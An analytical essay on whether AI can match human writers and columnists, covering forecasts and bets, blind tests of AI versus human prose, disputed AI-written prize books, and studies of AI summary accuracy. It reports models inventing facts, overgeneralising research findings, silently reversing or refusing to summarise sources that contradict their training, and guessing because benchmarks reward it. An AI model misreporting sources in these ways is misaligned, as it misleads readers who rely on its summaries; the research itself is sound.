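In December 2026 Altman predicted that expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him talking about science, engineering and building things, but not literature.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. The first matters much less for writing a public health newsletter than for a household robot, but a writer with no lasting memory couldn't keep her earlier promises to readers.

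Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He also complained that ChatGPT seems to have only about three jokes, because models use a small part of the range of things they could write. Subscribers who read the same author every week would notice this repetition sooner than someone who reads a single story.

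The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has mostly challenged forecasts of general intelligence. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, he rejected Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. When that date passed, Amodei still expected powerful AI to be at least a year away. Marcus has also made a bet that covers several kinds of writing.

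### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The two say the tasks require three levels of ability, which seem to follow the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
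|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn almost any new video game |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify |

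Six of the ten tasks involve understanding stories or writing for people, but none of the ten tests whether readers come back. Three of the six explicitly forbid making things up, which suggests that Marcus sees accuracy as a bigger weakness than style. The obituary task is closest to the newsletter writer's job, because it requires both engaging prose and reliable sources. A later amendment raised its standard to that of New York Times obituaries, which few ordinary adults could write.

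Under the bet, a task counts if a system could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Developers can adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Each will donate his own amount whatever happens, so what they are really betting is the right to choose who gets the money. With p as the chance of at least eight successes, the terms favour Brundage only if

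2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't reveal how confident Marcus is.

Literature could decide the result. The Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks look like the hardest three, and Brundage can fail only two, so he needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven. Success at any of the three may have seemed very unlikely in early 2025, but the mathematical results of 2026 make a win through scientific discovery easier to imagine. If the judges accepted a discovery as "paradigm-shifting", he could win even if the system wrote mediocre novels.

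The bet had a year left to run at the end of 2026. The forecasters' 17% estimate is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

### A Turing test by the end of 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. The bet's test is much harder than the short chats usually reported in the news.

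Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with four candidates, a computer and three people, for 24 hours of interviews in total. All the candidates try to seem human and may invent life stories. The computer has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people.

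Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 3 and 1, so its median is 3. If the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 2, it passes the ranking test, because it seems more human than two of them. This requirement is strict because even if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would sometimes come last by chance.

In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a test under these rules before 2030. On Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the chance was 60% in July 2025. The Manifold question resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won. The difference may reflect doubts that anyone will run a proper test with a suitable system.

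AI companies generally train their chatbots to say that they are AI, and a machine would have to lie about this for hours to win. Anonymous commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* doubted any company would build such a deceptive system. One commenter thought Kurzweil should therefore lose under a literal reading of the rules, though either man might concede first. Nobody had won by the end of 2026.

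When the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed the Turing test, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Even passing his test wouldn't show that a machine can keep a newsletter's readers. They know who is writing to them and would probably leave if they caught the author inventing a life story.

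### Writers, publishers and books under suspicion

Corn began his experiment after discussing the future with another author in a bar. They decided that AI couldn't yet replace their own work, which combines new reporting with analysis, but they were less sure about histories, recipe books, short stories and novels. Corn sends out a newsletter about twice a week for $5 a month, so he knows this work from experience, but he also has an obvious reason to believe that AI will replace it last.

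Several scandals in 2026 suggest that AI may already be passing some professional checks. In *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, Schmidt, Michel and Brammer discuss a first crime novel that reportedly drew 14 bidders and sold for $2 million before agents withdrew it. The agents said they could no longer confirm how the manuscript was written. The author denies using AI and has hired a lawyer. In October the detection program Pangram classified the story that had won the Caine Prize for African Writing as AI-generated. The author's agency says the work is his own, and the organisers were still investigating in November.

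If the suspicions are right, experienced publishers or judges chose AI-written fiction over human work. Otherwise, these cases are evidence of how suspicious publishing has become, not of how well machines write. Pangram rated all 25 earlier Caine winners as human-written, which makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule one out. Philenews' *Το τεχνητό «χέρι» πάνω στο χειρόγραφο* warns that detectors wrongly flag some human writing, especially by non-native English speakers.

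Even a confirmed case wouldn't settle the Pulitzer task. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that AI could win prizes before it becomes a great writer, because judges may not recognise its habits. Marcus and Brundage's judges will face the same difficulty when they decide whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber".

The evidence that writers are using AI is stronger than the evidence that AI writes well. Philenews cites a July 2026 study of 14,419 self-published works of fiction on Amazon, in which about 20% had AI text in more than a quarter of the book. None of those books disclosed it. They had a smaller share of sales but were taking a growing number of places in the top rankings. Some publishers and prizes have responded by excluding suspected books, while France now has an award for literature co-written with AI, according to The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* (2026).

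### What editors expect

News executives are worried about the next few years, but their forecasts are mostly about how people will find news. Reuters Institute's *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* found that only 38% of the executives it surveyed were confident about journalism's prospects. The Wire reports that the survey covered 280 people from 51 countries. They expected search engines to send publishers far fewer readers as AI answers questions directly, and worried about low public trust and attacks by politicians. An executive could have all these fears and still think that AI writes badly.

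The institute separately asked 17 experts how AI would change news in 2026. iMEdD Lab's *Reuters Institute* lists AI systems becoming a main gateway to news as one of the five main themes in their answers. This is a forecast of adoption, and the change it describes threatens newsletter writers as central controls threatened lamplighters.

Journalists and editors disagree about what readers will want. For *Visions of 2050* (2025), the Columbia Journalism Review asked twelve of them about the next 25 years. Emma Tucker, who edits the Wall Street Journal, expects journalists to have a more direct and conversational relationship with their audiences, and audiences to care more about where their news comes from. Katie Drummond of Wired expects human journalism to grow stronger as people tire of AI content, though she admits this may be optimistic. The independent journalist Taylor Lorenz expects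 most people to get their information from AI systems tailored to them.

These forecasts can all come true if people report the news and AI delivers it. Tucker and Drummond sell human journalism, which gives them reason to expect demand for it to last, but they also see which articles keep subscribers, and AI executives usually don't. Neither Tucker nor Drummond can know how readers would respond to an AI writer much better than today's. Dave Jorgenson, a video journalist, compares AI to email, which everybody uses but which hasn't taken over everything else. That comparison looks too modest after a year in which AI solved hard mathematical problems, although he was describing how much AI helps a newsroom.

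In *On AI Predictions for Journalism, a Plea for Modesty*, Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, says he thinks the news industry should be less certain about its AI predictions. He recalls that in the 1990s publishers adopted the slogan "information wants to be free" and ignored the next phrase, that it also "wants to be expensive". He blames the slogan for a decade of delay in charging readers online. He is confident that AI will do more newsroom tasks and that many of its current faults will disappear, but he doubts that anyone can project current trends to 2030 or 2035, because nobody knows how ordinary people will choose to use AI. Copyright cases that may reach the Supreme Court add to the uncertainty.

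Tofel wants newsrooms to build more AI products for readers now, despite the uncertainty. He worries that a kind of Luddism, which he says unions often encourage, is slowing newsrooms down.

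## Blind tests of AI writing against human writing

Forecasters disagree about how well AI writes now and how fast it will improve. Blind tests are the best way to settle the first question, because the judges don't know which texts came from AI. These tests show that AI can beat trained writers in texts of about a page, but almost nobody has tested longer texts this way.

### Poems by an early chatbot

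Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Chaucer and Sylvia Plath. They kept the first five poems it produced for each poet instead of choosing the best. Each of 1,634 people then read five real poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, because they tended to mistake the imitations for real poems.

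Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five real and five imitated. The imitations scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every imitation scored higher than every real poem. If the two groups were equally good, chance would put all five imitations on top once in 252 times.

This result reflects the taste of typical adults, since about 90% of the people in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think that these readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, and that they mistook the complexity of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Davis (2024) had a much lower opinion of the same poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both views could be right, because a banal poem can still please someone who rarely reads poetry.

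ChatGPT's early prose did less well, even against amateurs. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave similar prompts to ChatGPT and 100 students, then had 380 people each read one of the stories. Readers found ChatGPT's stories as entertaining and novel as the students', but became less absorbed in them. This seems to be partly because ChatGPT used personal pronouns sparingly.

### Imitating fifty authors

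*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested AI on a harder task, imitating acclaimed authors. The study paid 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (the Master of Fine Arts is the highest US degree in creative writing) $75 per excerpt to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Three LLMs, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task. The writers and the models all worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

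The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages the writers had to imitate, so that the model couldn't memorise them.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI excerpt at a time and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the excerpt closer to the original author's style.

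The paper gives the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If p is the chance that a judge chooses the AI excerpt, the odds ratio is the odds of choosing AI divided by the odds of choosing the human text:

OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio of 1.87 means that judges chose the AI writing about 58% of the time, not almost twice as often as the human writing. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

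| Judges and question | AI with prompting only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, better written | 27% chose AI (OR 0.13) | 58% chose AI (OR 1.87) |
| MFA writers, closer to the author's style | 29% (OR 0.16) | 74% (OR 8.16) |
| General readers, better written | 57% (OR 1.82) | 70% (OR 5.42) |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% (OR 1.06) | 80% (OR 16.65) |

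Fine-tuning therefore changed the experts' preferences a great deal. Their preference for AI on quality after fine-tuning could still be very small, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning, compared with the 73% implied by the odds ratio. The higher figure may count the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair.

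The fine-tuning result also depends on only 30 AI excerpts, one from each fine-tuned model, even though it draws on thousands of judgements. And the human writers were at a disadvantage because they had to imitate someone else's voice, which a columnist doesn't have to do.

The detailed instructions matter more for the newsletter writer, because she has to decide what to write about every week, and neither the people nor the models in the experiment had to do that. The experiment shows that AI can write a good page from a good plan, but not that it can come up with the plan.

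All three models date from 2024. The best models of 2026 may write much better with prompting alone, though Altman admitted that OpenAI had neglected the prose of GPT-5.2.

Even so, fine-tuning is already cheap enough to matter to columnists. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning the raw text into a book. Imitations weren't noticeably better for authors who had published more. Ten years of a weekly newsletter with 1,000-word issues comes to about half a million words, as much as several novels, so a company with the archive could probably train a passable imitation of the writer now.

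### Why experts and general readers disagree

Lay readers slightly preferred the excerpts from AI models that had not been fine-tuned, while experts rejected them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon looked at the reasons that 131 lay readers and the 28 experts gave for their choices. The lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and whether these served the meaning.

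The experts also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On the quality of prompted AI writing, agreement was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. The experts may agree because they can see real faults, or because MFA programmes have taught them the same taste. The general readers had almost no common standard, so the 57% figure is a slight average preference among people who mostly liked different things.

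That makes a blind test a poor guide to which writer would keep a newsletter's subscribers. A columnist whom one reader in five loves and the rest dislike would lose almost every blind comparison, but she could still make a good living from the readers who love her.

Clichés explain some of what fine-tuning changed. Before fine-tuning, the experts liked an excerpt less the more confidently the detection program Pangram identified it as AI, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. So at least some of chatbots' familiar style comes from how companies train them by default, and a developer can remove it.

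Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred excerpts AI had written. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some now saw the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. This is a reasonable view of why people write, but it changes the standard to one that blind tests cannot measure.

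### Short stories and passages since 2025

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence tested a newer model in August 2025. He and three other established authors each wrote a story about a demon, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. Readers of his blog rated all eight stories, each about 350 words long. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the readers couldn't reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and preferred the AI ones.

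Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, points out that his authors normally write long series and that AI does best at very short fiction. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* calls the human stories weak. The best of them, by Robin Hobb, depends on the surprise that a girl has summoned a demon, but readers already knew that every story had a demon. The AI still beat professional novelists, but they were writing in a form they rarely use, and the stories were not their best work.

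Chakrabarty and colleagues report that over 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz in March 2026 that paired AI passages with human ones, and that 54% preferred the AI passages. According to *I might not be human, after all* (2026), the quiz had only five pairs, which the newspaper labelled literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. For each pair, Anthropic's Claude chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all the human passages were especially good, and that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of them. With so many readers, 54% precisely measures how people reacted to these five pairs, but five other pairs could easily have produced 45% or 60%.

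An experiment by Deena Skolnick Weisberg's team at Villanova University, published in 2026, also used too few stories. The Greek magazine LiFO reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The human stories came from respected literary magazines, according to the Ukrainian news site Channel 24. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories as more absorbing and of higher quality, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. But even if all three AI stories had beaten all three human ones, that would happen by chance once in 20 times if the two groups were equally good, no matter how many people read them.

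The team also gave 905 people two stories on the same theme and asked them to pick the one written by AI. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in another. Experience with literature helped little, but people who knew AI systems well did somewhat better. Readers may therefore get better at spotting AI prose as they see more of it, and the same text that wins a blind test in 2026 might not win a later one.

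### What a single story can't show

AI stories resemble one another in ways that a reader of only one can't see. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories that human authors and five LLMs wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. The researchers described each story by 304 narrative features, ignoring style, and trained a program to tell human from AI stories. It scored 93.9% on a measure that gives both groups equal weight, even after the researchers edited the stories to disguise their style. The five models' stories clustered together, while human authors made more unusual choices.

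The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human stories presumably came from many different people. A single columnist also has favourite structures and themes. To find out whether a model is more repetitive than one writer, researchers would have to compare a hundred pieces by each.

*2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a forum post by networked, quotes the writer Gwern, who noticed that many of the contest's stories could be read as allegories about powerless chatbots that deserve more autonomy. Most of the judges missed this when they read the semi-finalists. This is one reader's interpretation, but it suggests that even judges reading AI fiction closely can overlook a recurring theme.

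### Journalism and other professional copy

Readers find it hard to recognise AI-written news. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people about articles by six LLMs and by human writers. They found no reliable sign that people could tell the difference for any of the models. The study might have missed a small ability to do so, since each person judged only about two articles.

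Some readers of the journalism magazine CJR did a little better on a quiz where they had to say which of two news story openings came from a news site and which from ChatGPT. The average score was about 60% over nearly 1,500 attempts. ChatGPT took the same quiz and got four out of five right. Both tests measure whether AI can pass for a journalist. Neither group of readers had to say which article was better, so a dull but competent report would pass.

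*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, measures quality. Its tasks come from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, including editors and journalists. Experienced people from the same field compared the models' work with the experts' work without knowing which was which. By October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work overall, and their performance was improving at a roughly steady rate.

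That average includes occupations with little writing, so models could do better or worse than that at journalism. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. One more success would therefore raise the editors' score by 20 percentage points, so even a separate score for editors would be weak evidence. OpenAI also sells the models it is testing, although anyone can check the published tasks.

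This kind of test is the most relevant to the newsletter writer because it uses working professionals and real assignments. But each assignment ends when the expert hands in the work. An editor who receives one good article from an AI system still doesn't know whether the next fifty will be as good or, more importantly for a public health column, whether the facts are right.

### Longer texts

Lawrence's low opinion of AI's longer work comes from reading an AI-written book that someone had misrepresented to him. He called it awful, although "page by page, it wasn't terrible". He wrote that over a longer stretch, AI repeats itself and loses track of the plot. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool for writers, lists similar complaints from earlier research, including clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. It also notes that newer models seem to be improving.

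Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed in 2025 that an LLM couldn't write a long narrative without help, but thought it was only a matter of time before one could. They defended their short excerpts as the building blocks of longer work. This is partly right, since a good novel needs good pages. But a novel can have good pages and still be bad, as Lawrence's example shows, so winning a blind test with 450 words doesn't predict winning one with 100,000.

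The closest thing to a blind test of longer literary prose is a study of translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares professional translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a strong LLM-based system. Readers preferred the human versions, though preferences varied a lot from book to book. Automatic scoring programs gave the AI versions higher scores. Readers also often favoured whichever version they believed was human, so prejudice may explain some of the gap.

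There were few readers, but if the result holds up, it is more damaging for AI because a translator doesn't have to invent the plot. The original author had already solved the problems of plot and character that are hardest for LLMs, and readers still preferred the professional translator's sentences.

### Books that sold, and books that publishers withdrew

No publisher seems to have run a fair test of a whole AI novel, so the best evidence comes from scandals. Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and it climbed Amazon's sales charts. Rowe's *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves* reports that Hachette bought the rights, published the book in Britain that November and withdrew it in March 2026, after selling just under 1,900 printed copies there. Pangram's founder said about 78% of the text appeared to be AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI and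 says an acquaintance she hired to edit the manuscript may have done so.

If the 78% is roughly right, editors at a major publisher accepted a mostly AI-written novel, and thousands of people read it. That doesn't mean it was good. It averaged 3.5 stars from nearly 5,000 ratings on the review site Goodreads, though some of those may have been protests. The Week reports that the New York Times found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Ordinary readers had raised doubts in online forums before the founder's analysis, which suggests that attentive people notice the patterns of AI writing over a whole book.

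Thélyson Orélien was an unknown writer whose first novel reached the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. The Straits Times' *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* describes the book as widely praised and due to appear in more than 20 countries. In September 2026 the Goncourt Academy removed it, citing findings that AI very probably wrote a large part of it and noting accusations of plagiarism. Philenews reports that in October his publisher said it had found signs of AI use in the metadata of his documents and ended their collaboration. Orélien insists that AI didn't write a single sentence, but he has stopped gathering evidence to prove it, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026).

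If the Academy is right, this is the strongest evidence so far that AI can produce a whole book that demanding readers admire. But metadata can show that someone used AI without showing how much of the book it wrote. A person may have planned the story, thrown away bad drafts and rewritten the dull parts, which are the tasks AI seems to do worst. The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk has said she uses AI while developing her novels, and few people would call those novels AI's work.

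Readers online accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detector also flagged their stories for AI use, according to Digital Trends. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. As with the Caine Prize story, these prizes count as wins for AI only if the accusations are true.

We can't estimate from these cases how often AI books succeed, because clumsy ones attract suspicion and a very good one might never be suspected, especially since Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts in the Chakrabarty study. Some of the accused writers may also be innocent. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, for example, says she can show drafts, handwritten notes and research for her book, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Records like these are better evidence of who wrote a book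 than anything in its prose.

### Between a page and a novel

For texts of a page or less, AI writes better than the typical adult and, with fine-tuning, probably better than a trained professional. It hasn't clearly matched the best writers. Judges in Porter and Machery's study preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, but they rarely read poetry, and nobody has had experts compare a model's writing with Atwood's or Han Kang's own work.

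AI can write professional copy that passes as human, and its work is probably close to professional quality when the assignment is well defined, though there is little evidence specific to writing. All the apparent successes with whole books are disputed, and it is unknown how much humans helped.

A newsletter falls between these lengths. A year of weekly issues is about as long as a short novel, but readers don't need to remember earlier issues to follow later ones. AI's trouble with long plots should matter less here than in fiction, though its tendency to repeat itself could matter more.

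A researcher could test this by giving a few hundred people twenty issues in a row, written either by a professional columnist or by a current model, and counting how many people were still reading at the twentieth. The researcher would hide the author and check the facts in both versions.

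## How reliable AI summaries are

Readers can enjoy a column without noticing that it misreports a study, so tests of which text people prefer can't measure accuracy. To measure it, journalists and researchers have compared thousands of AI answers and summaries with their sources. They found frequent errors, though the rate depends heavily on what they count as an error.

### How a summary can go wrong

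Most of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited chatbots' answers about the news. The overgeneralisation example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025).

| Failure | What happens | Example |
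|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The text contains something that no source supports | Perplexity made up a quotation from Birmingham City Council about a strike |
| Wrong attribution | The text credits a real statement to the wrong person or source | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's words about a minerals deal |
| Omission | The text leaves out something readers need | Copilot used a 2022 video to explain what NATO does and left out context about Ukraine |
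| Overgeneralisation | The text applies a result more widely than the study did | LLaMA 3.3 turned a 26-week result for two doses of a diabetes drug into a claim that the drug is "effective and safe" for young people |
| Lost uncertainty | The text presents something doubtful as settled | Gemini filled a gap in the known facts with explanation when it should have said that nobody knew |

Omissions are especially hard to catch, because an editor has to read the source to notice them.

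### Why models make these errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented facts to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid, and prove that a model that does badly at the simpler task must also make errors when it writes:

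error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data. The last two terms are often small. For example, there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

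Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But most AI tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Google's set of accuracy tests, shows this effect. On factual questions without web search, OpenAI's o3 declined to answer 1.9% and got 57.0% right. GPT-5 declined 13.3% and got 55.7% right, although it was right more often when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%).

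A different scoring rule could remove the reward for guessing. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and a blank earned none, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Developers could therefore reduce invented facts fairly quickly if the designers of the main tests changed their scoring.

This theory explains errors in quizzes better than errors in summaries, because a model that has the source doesn't need to remember rare facts. It does cover answers that contradict the user's own text. For example, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models overgeneralise for a different reason, which they didn't test. The people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to precise ones with qualifications.

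### Chatbots' answers about the news

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor issue in 81%.

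Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the overall rate, mainly because of its poor sourcing. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. The four were similar on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant issue with the quotation.

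When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot wrongly answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source.

The audit tested a harder task than summarising a document, because the chatbots also had to find the right sources and notice which were out of date. The newsletter writer could avoid some of these errors by choosing the sources herself. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and their journalists presumably knew they were marking AI answers. The journalists didn't mark any human answers to the same questions, so the 45% can't be compared with a human figure.

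The results are also old, from when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat in 2026.

### Summaries of research, by AI and by people

In a test closer to the newsletter writer's weekly work, Peters and Chin-Yee collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles, 4,900 in all, and checked whether their conclusions were broader than the originals'. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a number or qualifier and so applied to a whole category, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

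When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 61 and Claude's fell to 8. Across all the models given this instruction, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

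This study does have a human baseline, because NEJM Journal Watch, which digests research for doctors, had published expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' summaries. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the AI summaries would have.

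The human summaries in the comparison set a high bar, because experts wrote them for other experts. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might do worse. The comparison also left out Claude, whose summaries of the abstracts were the most careful. Some of the changes are also minor. For example, writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when the study found that it "did not", counts as a broader claim, but many editors would accept it.

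*Faithful by Design* (2026) examines summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of six aspects of faithfulness to the source, the models did worst at avoiding unsupported claims. Summaries for patients seemed slightly worse on this, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording. That would matter for a newsletter with ordinary readers, but the scores come from one person who marked 51 pairs of outputs.

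### When a source contradicts what the model has learned

AI systems seem to be particularly unreliable at reporting findings that contradict accepted advice, which a public health column sometimes has to do. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in whether the claim agreed with or contradicted what models have learned. The researchers had 22 models, including several training stages of the same models, summarise the documents. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate warning.

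Every model wrote faithful summaries less often when the document contradicted its training, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99% of its summaries faithful when the claim agreed with its training and 67% when it didn't. On safety-related topics, it usually failed by refusing to write the summary, which a user would notice. On the same topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the document's claim without warning in 47% of cases.

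Larger models often did worse. The gap was 7 points for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 26 for the largest. It grew most during a stage of training that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. In the largest Tulu 3 model, this stage increased the gap from 4 points to 31. Prompts that asked for faithful summaries didn't solve the problem.

A model can't tell a false claim from a surprising true one just by comparing it with what it learned earlier. If it silently corrects both, the newsletter will leave out the findings that should change readers' minds. This error comes from how developers train models, so it may persist as models become more capable. A developer might still want a model to refuse to repeat dangerous falsehoods, and few studies in good journals are as wrong as the invented ones.

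### Benchmark scores in 2026

FACTS Grounding, one of the tests on Google's leaderboard, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and asks for a long answer based only on that document. In the original version, AI judges first rejected answers that didn't properly address the request, then checked whether the document supported the remaining answers (Google DeepMind, 2024). Cheng and colleagues kept the same tasks but improved the judges. In their December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, with 74.2%.

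In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, so the best model failed nearly a quarter of the tasks. That score is two points above the earlier one, an increase about as large as the earlier score's margin of error. Some newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%, scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 got 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.

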